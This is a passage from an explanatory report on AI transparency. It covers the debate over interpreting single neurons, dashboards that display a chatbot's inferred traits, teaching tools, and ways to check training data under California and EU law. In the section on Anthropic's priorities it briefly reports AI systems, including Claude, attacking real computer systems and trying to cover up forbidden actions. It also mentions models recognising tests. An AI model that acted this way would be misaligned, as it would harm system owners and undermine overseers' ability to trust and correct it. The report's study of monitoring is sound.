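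The size argument seems strong against a complete explanation, but much weaker against answers to narrow questions. Anthropic's researchers could find out why Claude was answering in Russian without compressing the whole model. That case also weakens the claim that the field has produced almost nothing, but only partly, because a natural language autoencoder summarises a pattern across a whole activation without revealing the model's mechanism. Such summaries are closer to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

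### The dispute over single neurons

A much more optimistic view attracted wide attention in October 2026. Researchers had largely stopped studying neurons, the small units inside each layer, one at a time because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

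In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When he retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

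Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two sides separately. In the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Responses that seem odd can often be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

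He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone could count that as one job or three. An earlier project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. A gap this large must reflect different tools and standards as well as different models.

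In the November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron respond from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

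These results are impressive, but each has a limitation. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as vague as "American places" would distinguish a passage on Colorado from most other text. The imitation works when a neuron responds strongly, but the weak responses are the hard ones to describe. A 2.9% rise in error may also matter more than it seems, since Bushnaq warns that small increases can correspond to a large loss of training effort.

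Size is another problem, because a larger model can be cleaner in Goodfire's sense and still leave people with far more neurons to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest, but the number of neurons they needed rose about twentyfold.

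*Media Monitor* reports three other objections, all from before the November paper. Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

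The November experiments partly address Potts's objection, because the claim now rests on more than an impression, but they do much less to address Hilton's. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Someone could know what makes every neuron respond and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer about two medicines. Cammarata says that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

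Research from outside Goodfire provides some support. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier research had assumed. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the larger claim. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

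### Anthropic's change of priorities

While Goodfire was arguing that a full understanding had come closer, Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting away from its long-term goal of explaining neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had made this shift over the past year. The team now favours research that could help AI safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

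Jack Lindsey's reasons for looking inside language models are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text is becoming a weaker safeguard. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such acts, and the model's own account is poor evidence of that.

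Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described it as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams have therefore stopped making complete understanding their main goal. Their decisions don't show that complete understanding is impossible, but citizens probably can't expect a full account of how a chatbot works from these companies soon.

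### Why a successful analysis may not help a lay person

Suppose researchers examine a chatbot's activations as it tells the man that his two medicines are safe together. They find features for both drugs and for "no known interaction", and patching confirms that the answer depends on them. The man would know more about how the model reached its answer than any chatbot user does today, but he still would not know whether the medicines are safe together, because a model can rely on false information in the same way as true information.

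The analysis would also cover only part of what happened. In the Qwen experiment, the model kept 320 neuron activations in each layer for every token. A 300-token answer therefore has 96,000 per layer, more than anyone could read. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for this kind of research, lists 8.6 million neurons from nine models but only 1.3 million explanations from its community. A researcher has to choose which parts to show the man and might leave out the most important one.

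He would also have to trust the researchers' labels. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to follow a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tried a different collection of texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had descriptions in plain English, but still found it difficult to define which ones counted as a sign that Claude had recognised a test. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand to check their automatic grader. A lay reader who sees the label "no known interaction" cannot tell how well it would hold up under such checks.

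Most people also use chatbots whose activations they can't obtain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their method for several open-weight models, but only Anthropic can apply it to Claude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly complains that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose design is secret.

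## Showing a model's internal state to ordinary users

Lay people have few tools for looking inside a language model. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 interfaces that display or change a model's internal state. Only three are for lay users, and all three are dashboards next to a chat window. One shows what the model's activations suggest about the user, and the other two show traits of the chatbot. Other researchers have built teaching tools that let beginners explore how a model produces text.

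### What the chatbot has inferred about the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard built for the open-weight model LLaMa2Chat-13B. It shows estimates of the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage, and updates them during the chat.

The estimates come from probes, which are simple formulas that predict a known fact from a model's activations. Training them required conversations with users whose details were known. The researchers had no such conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 with imaginary users, such as a woman or someone over 64. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the model's activation at the last word.

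Users can also change an estimate. If someone sets gender to male, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations in ten layers, and the chatbot answers again. Changing an estimate can have odd effects. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

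Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers, so they were not typical users. The probes had been right at least 94% of the time on the invented conversations, but 78% of the time with these participants after six turns. Averaged over all turns, the probes were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). These figures leave out socioeconomic status, which the researchers did not ask participants about.

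Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got only eight days after setting his status to low. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting "didn't actually match my profile". The researchers had not anticipated some of these biases. But each finding is based on very few answers, which can differ by chance, and the numbers added to the activations to change a setting may push them further than a normal conversation would. The findings justify a proper test but don't prove discrimination.

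An estimate can be wrong about the user and still correctly show how the model is treating them. For example, one man's panel listed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see such estimates, and seven worried about privacy, for instance that companies could use them for advertising. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the estimates were right, and discovering stereotypes often lowered trust. It is encouraging that trust rose or fell depending on what people found. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether TalkTuner helped anyone predict the chatbot's answers.

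### Previewing the traits of a custom chatbot

Millions of people create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that previews the personality such a prompt will produce. It runs the prompt through the small model Llama-3.2-3B and shows 16 traits in eight opposing pairs, such as honest versus sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree). The traits appear as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

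Eighty people each designed a companion to give emotional support and predicted its traits. Then 42 of them saw the display and 38 did not. Everyone could chat for ten minutes and revise their prompt.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Still, people whose prompts scored higher on a trait tended to predict more of it, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do.

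Some of these mistakes may come from errors in the scores. When the researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express each trait at five levels, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, but under 60% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). The researchers also acknowledge that converting people's coarse ratings to the scores' scale may have exaggerated the mistakes.

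People found the display helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7, but it did not change what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the group without the display, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. Only trust after the chat clearly differed, averaging 5.60 out of 7 with the display and 5.13 without it (d = 0.46).

Higher trust does not by itself show that the display works. Suppose it correctly shows that one chatbot is honest and another is sycophantic. People who understood it would trust the first more and the second less, so average trust might not change. If trust rises whatever the display shows, people may just be reassured by seeing a chart. It is also uncertain whether the display raised trust here, because trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other during the session. Part of the gap between the groups may have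 existed before anyone saw the display.

Karny and colleagues argue that such a display can support informed consent even if it doesn't give people control. But in an interview for MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn concluded from the result that "transparency alone is not enough".

### How the trait score works

A preview based only on the system prompt can go out of date because a chatbot's behaviour may drift during a long conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore built a version that updates after every message. It uses a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and six pairs of traits: empathetic or unempathetic, toxic or respectful, romantic or platonic, sycophantic or honest, sophisticated or simplistic, and robotic or human-like.

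The researchers calculated the empathy score as follows, and the others in the same way:

1. Claude, a model from another company, wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for empathy and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job.
2. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers.
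3. Another model removed answers that did not show the intended trait.
4. The software averaged the activations for the empathetic answers and for the unempathetic ones. The difference between the two averages is the trait vector, *v*.
5. During a chat, the software takes the activation *a* at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies, and compares it with *v*.

The score is:

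$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{|v|^2}$$

To get *a*·*v*, the software multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adds the results. |*v*|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *v* is (3, 4), then |*v*|² is 9 + 16 = 25. An activation of (6, 8) scores (18 + 32) / 25 = 2, because it is twice *v*. An activation of (3, 1) scores (9 + 4) / 25 = 0.52. Only part of (3, 1) points in the direction of *v*, and the rest doesn't affect the score.

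A negative score means the opposite trait. The software rescales each trait's scores using the most extreme ones from simulated conversations, so that people can compare scores for empathy and toxicity.

To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at ten levels. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the level, which accounted for at least 90% of their variation for each of the six traits. Three people, one of them an author, rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point out of ten on average.

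This is good evidence that the score reflects how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, because the three raters judged the instructions and not the chatbot's replies. The researchers also chose which layer's activations to use based on the same test, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

### Testing the moving display

None of the study's 246 participants saw a display in the first session. In the second, 81 again saw none, 85 saw a static display based on the system prompt, and 80 saw one that updated. The updating display also charted how a trait had changed and highlighted the biggest shift after each message. In both sessions, participants read the system prompt, predicted the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated how the chatbot had behaved.

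The researchers measured each person's error by comparing the ratings with the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t-\text{score}_t)^2}$$

In the first session, the average error in people's ratings, compared with the scores, was 0.57 for a chatbot set up as an ordinary assistant and 0.63 for one set up for role-play. After people talked to the chatbot, the errors were higher, at 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average score for the conversation.

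The table compares people who had a display in the second session with those who had none. The differences in error, given in standard deviations, are negative, which means that people with a display did better.

| When people rated the traits | Score used for comparison | Difference in error (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt alone | −0.49 |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | −0.36 |
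| After the chat | At the last message | −0.35 |

The researchers' main result (*d* = −0.36) means that a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The moving display also led to smaller errors than the static one (*d* = −0.32), but it was not reliably better on the other measures. The displays helped mostly with the role-play chatbot, whose traits shifted more.

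The first row mainly shows that people could read the chart, since they had it in front of them while predicting. The ratings after the chat were harder because people had to combine many readings, so Karny and colleagues argue that participants did not just copy the answer from the display.

This is only partly convincing, because participants' ratings were checked against the same scores the display had shown. Someone who roughly remembered the chart would do well even if the chart was wrong. One participant asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so this counted as a very large error. But the participant had read the replies and may have been right. People who had seen neither the display nor the scores would have to judge the replies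 to settle such cases.

The study's other encouraging result is that the display seems to have kept people from becoming overconfident. People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end than at the start, although their ratings were no more accurate. People with a display showed no such rise, but the display doesn't seem to have lowered their confidence either. The rise in the group without a display was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

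### Letting beginners experiment on a model

Teaching tools are meant instead to help people understand language models in general. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) runs GPT-2 on a web page and animates how text passes through the model's parts. Users can enter their own text and adjust the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of the next token is. In a study with 90 people, non-experts learned more from the tool than from a blog post or a video. More than 490,000 people have used it.

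It teaches how a model is built, but it doesn't let people change an activation and see what happens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let beginners do such experiments. It uses the logit lens to show, in a grid, which words the activations favour at each layer. A user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one sentence's grid to another's, for example from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum.

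Before building PatchLens, the researchers had 13 philosophy graduate students try the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers before the model output "co", presumably for "copilot", but didn't know how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour. Several students wanted to change the activations as well as look at them, so PatchLens also offers patching.

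The main study randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, then gave them a 13-question test. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The data are consistent with anything from a 2.78-question advantage for Transformer Explainer to a 0.34-question advantage for PatchLens. The study therefore detected no advantage for PatchLens, which may well have taught less. One question depended on the word "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial never uses, but excluding it removed only about a quarter of the gap. The study had no pre-test and no group without a tool, so it can't show how much either tool taught.

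The way people used the tools differed far more. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Many borrowed the form of a tutorial example and changed the content. One person followed "Cats are made up of small mice" with "Dogs are made up of small" to see whether the model would continue the pattern.

Writing prompts is useful because it lets people test their own ideas about a model, which they can't do if they only read examples. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying new ones, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The difference in how much users write prompts may come from these design choices and have little to do with seeing activations.

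### Captions written by another model

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a tool that adds plain-language captions to the charts researchers use. ELIA analyses the open model OLMo-2 7B and shows a heatmap of the words that influenced the output, a map of which kind of task the prompt resembles, and a circuit graph. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes each caption from an image of the chart and some key figures.

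ELIA then checks the captions. Qwen splits its own text into separate claims. The software compares the numerical claims with the data, and Qwen judges the vaguer ones. In the researchers' tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed, but some passed too easily. For example, one caption said that the early layers "dissect and encode the fundamental elements of the input text". Qwen accepted this because it matched "a well-established general principle", but a general principle isn't evidence of what those layers did with that prompt.

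Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three questions about each type of chart. Those new to language models got 95% right and the most experienced got 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the captions helped close the gap between beginners and experts. The study can't show this, because everyone had captions and the questions were easy enough for almost everyone to get full marks. Participants also found the heatmap confusing and often relied on the person running the session for context.

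### Choices in designing a display

A designer first has to decide how many traits to show. TalkTuner shows four characteristics, and Karny and colleagues stopped at six pairs of traits to avoid overwhelming people. A short list is easier to follow but can leave out what a user most needs to know. The first study included hallucination but the second did not, so the newer display would offer little to someone asking whether two medicines are safe together.

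The names of the traits matter as much as their number. In these tools, researchers chose the names, and other models wrote most of the examples that define the traits. "Honest" is defined as the opposite of sycophantic, so a high score suggests that the chatbot isn't flattering the user, but someone could easily take it to mean that the answers are true. Chen and colleagues planned to include non-binary users but dropped the category because the invented conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text, don't need a fixed list, but their descriptions often contain false claims.

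TalkTuner's users could change the model's state to correct a wrong estimate, and doing so helped them find biases that they could not have found by looking at the panel alone. However, Huang and colleagues warn that this kind of steering can have side effects on unrelated behaviour and doesn't work equally well in all situations. A cautious design would therefore show the answers from before and after the change side by side.

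The hardest problem is noticing when a reading is wrong. TalkTuner's users know their own age and gender, so they can spot mistakes about them. With a trait such as sycophancy, users can only compare the score with the chatbot's replies. If the two disagree, the score may reflect something that isn't visible in the text, or it may be wrong. A useful check would be forward simulation, in which people predict the chatbot's replies to new messages with and without the display. The trait studies asked people only to predict or rate the scores.

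All these tools need the model's activations, which closed services don't provide, so they run on open-weight models. The dashboards use small models because people expect a quick reply, but Karny and colleagues rejected two smaller models for producing inconsistent conversations. In Lincroft and colleagues' study, PatchLens ran a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, on a shared research facility, but it works with short prompts and predicts one token at a time.

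A trait vector works only for the model it came from, so these displays cannot be moved to ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers would have to build their own. Pataranutaporn told MIT that such tools could become as common as nutrition labels. A food label is credible partly because a laboratory can measure the sugar without the manufacturer's help. Only the company could calculate a closed chatbot's scores, and Karny and colleagues warn that it could understate sycophancy to make its product look safer.

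## Finding out what a model was trained on

Only a model's developer has the full record of what it was trained on. The model's weights don't contain a list of the texts it learned from, and a chatbot can't supply one, because it generates its answer to "Was my blog in your training data?" in the same way as any other text. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer to publish the data, as a few developers do, or to describe it, as California and the European Union (EU) now require.

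### Is a particular text or picture in the data?

A food writer who wants to know whether a chatbot learned from the recipes on her blog can search its training data for one of her own sentences, if the developer has published that data. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory) launched infini-gram, a free search tool that counts how often a phrase occurs in several large public text collections.

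The tool is fast because its makers indexed the text in advance. They sorted every position in a collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "fold in the hazelnuts" begins are next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. If these are entries 5,000,120 and 5,000,131, the phrase occurs 12 times.

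A recipe writer who wants to know whether her work is in a collection of training data should search it for an odd run of eight to twelve words that nobody else is likely to have written. A match shows that her words are in the collection, though perhaps through another site that copied them. Finding no match is weaker evidence that they are absent, because the collection may hold an earlier version of the recipe or one with different punctuation.

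In 2022 the company Spawning launched Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could enter a name or upload an image to search LAION-5B. This dataset lists more than five billion links to captioned web images, and parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The search returns similar pictures, so artists have to check whether a result is their own work. LAION, the group behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images. It released a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

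Newspapers and magazines have built simpler searches. In 2023 the Washington Post let readers enter a website's name and see how much of C4, a public collection of web pages, came from it. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* calls this a "necessary but insufficient" stand-in for ChatGPT's secret data. The Atlantic has published searchable lists of pirated books, including the LibGen library, which court records connect to Meta's models.

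Lawsuits sometimes reveal more about training data. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors came with a searchable list of nearly half a million books. A title on that list means that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy, but not necessarily that it trained a released model on the book. Even a court can struggle to get a full answer. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and that the judge found this hard to believe.

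Asking companies directly has not worked well. Researchers at two Californian universities sent personal-data requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the responses addressed the question about training data.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns an EU case against Google involving the publisher Like Company. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but he presumed that the Gemini chatbot had used them to answer users' questions. A chatbot can fetch an article from the web while it answers, so finding an article's text in an answer does not prove that the model was trained on it. The opinion advises the Court of Justice but does not bind it.

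### What kinds of material do the data contain?

A school may care more about how much of the data is in its pupils' languages than about any single text. What's In My Big Data, a tool released in 2023, measures features of whole collections, such as the most common websites, document lengths, repeated passages and email addresses. It takes some programming to use, so a school would need help. Other tools screen the text for biased language, but they don't test how the finished model treats people.

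Raw document counts can overstate how much different text a collection contains. *What's In My Big Data* found that about half the documents in two popular collections were duplicates. If 150 of a collection's 200 Welsh documents are copies of one weather page, a model has only 51 different Welsh documents to learn from.

Developers also train on some sources more than others. If encyclopaedia articles make up 5% of a collection, and the developer trains on them three times but on everything else once, they make up nearly 14% of the training text (15 parts in 110). A list of datasets without these proportions gives only a rough idea of what the model was trained on.

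### Where did the material come from, and under what licence?

The usual way to record a dataset's origin is a datasheet. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists what a datasheet should cover: why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is for, and how they distribute and maintain it. A dataset card has a similar purpose and appears on the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Data Nutrition Label condenses this information into a visual summary with warnings, probably the easiest format for a lay reader.

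All three depend on what the creators knew and chose to write down. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) explains that when developers combine datasets, details of their origins and permitted uses often disappear or get mixed up. It reports on an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, which found that over 70% lacked some licence information. The researchers then built the Data Provenance Explorer, which lets people filter datasets by source, licence and permitted use and produces a readable summary of each.

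A dataset's licence may not cover all the material in it. Someone who compiles a million web pages can license the compilation, but can't grant rights to a food writer's recipes on those pages. A company that wants to build on a dataset therefore has to check who owns the original material as well as which licence the compiler chose.

### Which documents lie behind an answer?

Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so it can search those data for the words in a model's answer. In April 2025 it launched a tool for this, OLMoTrace, which users can run without programming by clicking a button in Ai2's online chat. Techzine reports that one of the models, OLMo 2 32B, was trained on more than 3.2 billion documents.

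HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* gives a sentence about Lady Gaga's career as an example of something to trace. Suppose a user asks how she became famous, and OLMo's answer includes "She broke through with her debut album, The Fame, which came out in August 2008." A trace might go like this, with invented results:

1. The user presses the button under the answer.
2. The software looks for runs of words that occur in exactly the same form in the training data. It uses the same kind of sorted list as infini-gram.
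3. It keeps the longest and rarest runs and highlights them. Here these are "with her debut album, The Fame" and "which came out in August 2008".
4. It shows documents that contain them, starting with those that share the most words with the question and answer.
5. The user opens the documents. A music magazine's profile contains the first phrase and confirms the year. The second phrase comes from a review of a phone.

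The phone review obviously has nothing to do with Lady Gaga, and the user found that out only by opening it. The magazine profile is much more convincing, but it need not have caused the answer either. To prove that it did, researchers would have to remove it from the data, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. This is the same reasoning as in activation patching, applied to the training data. The results could look like this, again with invented figures:

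| Training data | Probability that the model gives the year as 2008 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Without the magazine profile | 0.90 |
| Without all 400 documents that contain the first phrase | 0.70 |
| Without every document that gives the year in any wording | 0.05 |

The profile had no effect by itself because 399 other documents contained the same phrase. All 400 together account for only part of the answer. Most of the rest comes from documents that give the year in other words, which OLMoTrace can't find because it looks for exact matches.

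Each row after the first requires another full training run, so nobody does this for a large model. Researchers have developed methods that estimate a document's influence with less computation, but *OLMoTrace* (2025) notes that these still need too much for trillions of tokens.

Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, says only that people can see how models "may have learned" certain word sequences. The HKUST guide goes too far by presenting the tool as an answer to "Where did you learn that?" The tool is better suited to checking a claim against a document or noticing that a supposedly original phrase is a copy.

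For factual questions, readers can trace an answer to its sources more reliably if the system looks them up while answering. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) describes a project with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay in which a chatbot answers from official datasets and identifies the ones it used.

The table compares the search tools and gives their launch dates. A tool can shut down or keep searching an old version of a dataset, so users should check whether it is still running and which version it searches before relying on a result.

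| Tool | Who made it | What it covers | Skill needed | Launched | Does it reach closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | University of Washington and Ai2 | Phrases in public text collections | Little | 2024 | Only if they used the same collections |
| What's In My Big Data | Ai2 and university researchers | Contents of public collections | Programming | 2023 | Only if they used the same collections |
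| Data Provenance Explorer | Research group led from MIT | Sources and licences of public datasets | Little | 2023 | No |
| OLMoTrace | Ai2 | Answers of Ai2's own models | None | 2025 | No |
| Have I Been Trained | Spawning | Images in LAION-5B | None | 2022 | Only if they used LAION-5B |
| Website and book searches | Washington Post, The Atlantic | C4, pirated books | None | 2023 | Partly, where court records name the data |

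### What California's law has produced

For closed models, people mostly have to rely on what the law makes developers disclose. California's law AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released to Californians since 2022, including free services. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's twelve topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the number and types of data points. They must disclose whether the data include protected works, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. They must also describe any cleaning or processing, state when they collected the data and first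 used them, and disclose any use of synthetic (AI-generated) data. The law does not require a searchable list of works.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that its data "may be protected by copyright" and that some "may include personal information". A food writer can't learn anything about her blog from the summary, and a school can't use it to compare two of OpenAI's models.

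AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

### What the EU's law has produced

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for web data they must give the names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

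Even a complete list might not help the food writer. The template ranks domains by how much content the developer took from each. A developer that scraped 20 million sites would name only the top two million, and would probably leave out a small recipe blog.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers the question about domains with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", so a reader can't identify the specific domains used. It is still more informative than the Californian summary.

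| Topic | OpenAI's California summary | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All together | One model |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" across text, images, audio and video | More than 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages |
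| Websites named | None | None |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013 for crawled data |
| Users' data | Used, with an opt-out | Used, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with an opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |

The two starting dates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI did not exist in March 2013, so that date may refer to older pages that OpenAI obtained from someone else. Neither summary explains the discrepancy.

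The summary names Common Crawl, which has a public index, so the food writer can look up her blog's address and see which crawls contain it. OpenAI doesn't disclose which crawls it used or which pages it filtered out, so a match makes it plausible that GPT-6 Astra was trained on her recipes but doesn't prove it. The summary also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If her web host keeps visitor logs, she can check whether GPTBot fetched her pages. She can also use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to tell GPTBot not to fetch her pages in future, though this won't remove anything from a model that OpenAI has already trained.

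Providers published many more summaries of their training data as enforcement approached. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had found 39 summaries. By early December it had found 80, though its preliminary list of models missing a required summary had also grown, from 20 to 46.

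The quality of the summaries has improved less. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list by the AI Accountability Lab, grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. Seven of the 64 summaries graded so far got an A+ for usefulness, including those for Apertus, a Swiss public model, and for models from the French company Pleias. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft got higher than a C for usefulness. The researchers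 designed the grading themselves and argue for stricter disclosure, but anyone can check their main complaint by searching the summaries for a website's name.

A summary could also be wrong without anyone noticing. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

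### Why developers keep their data secret

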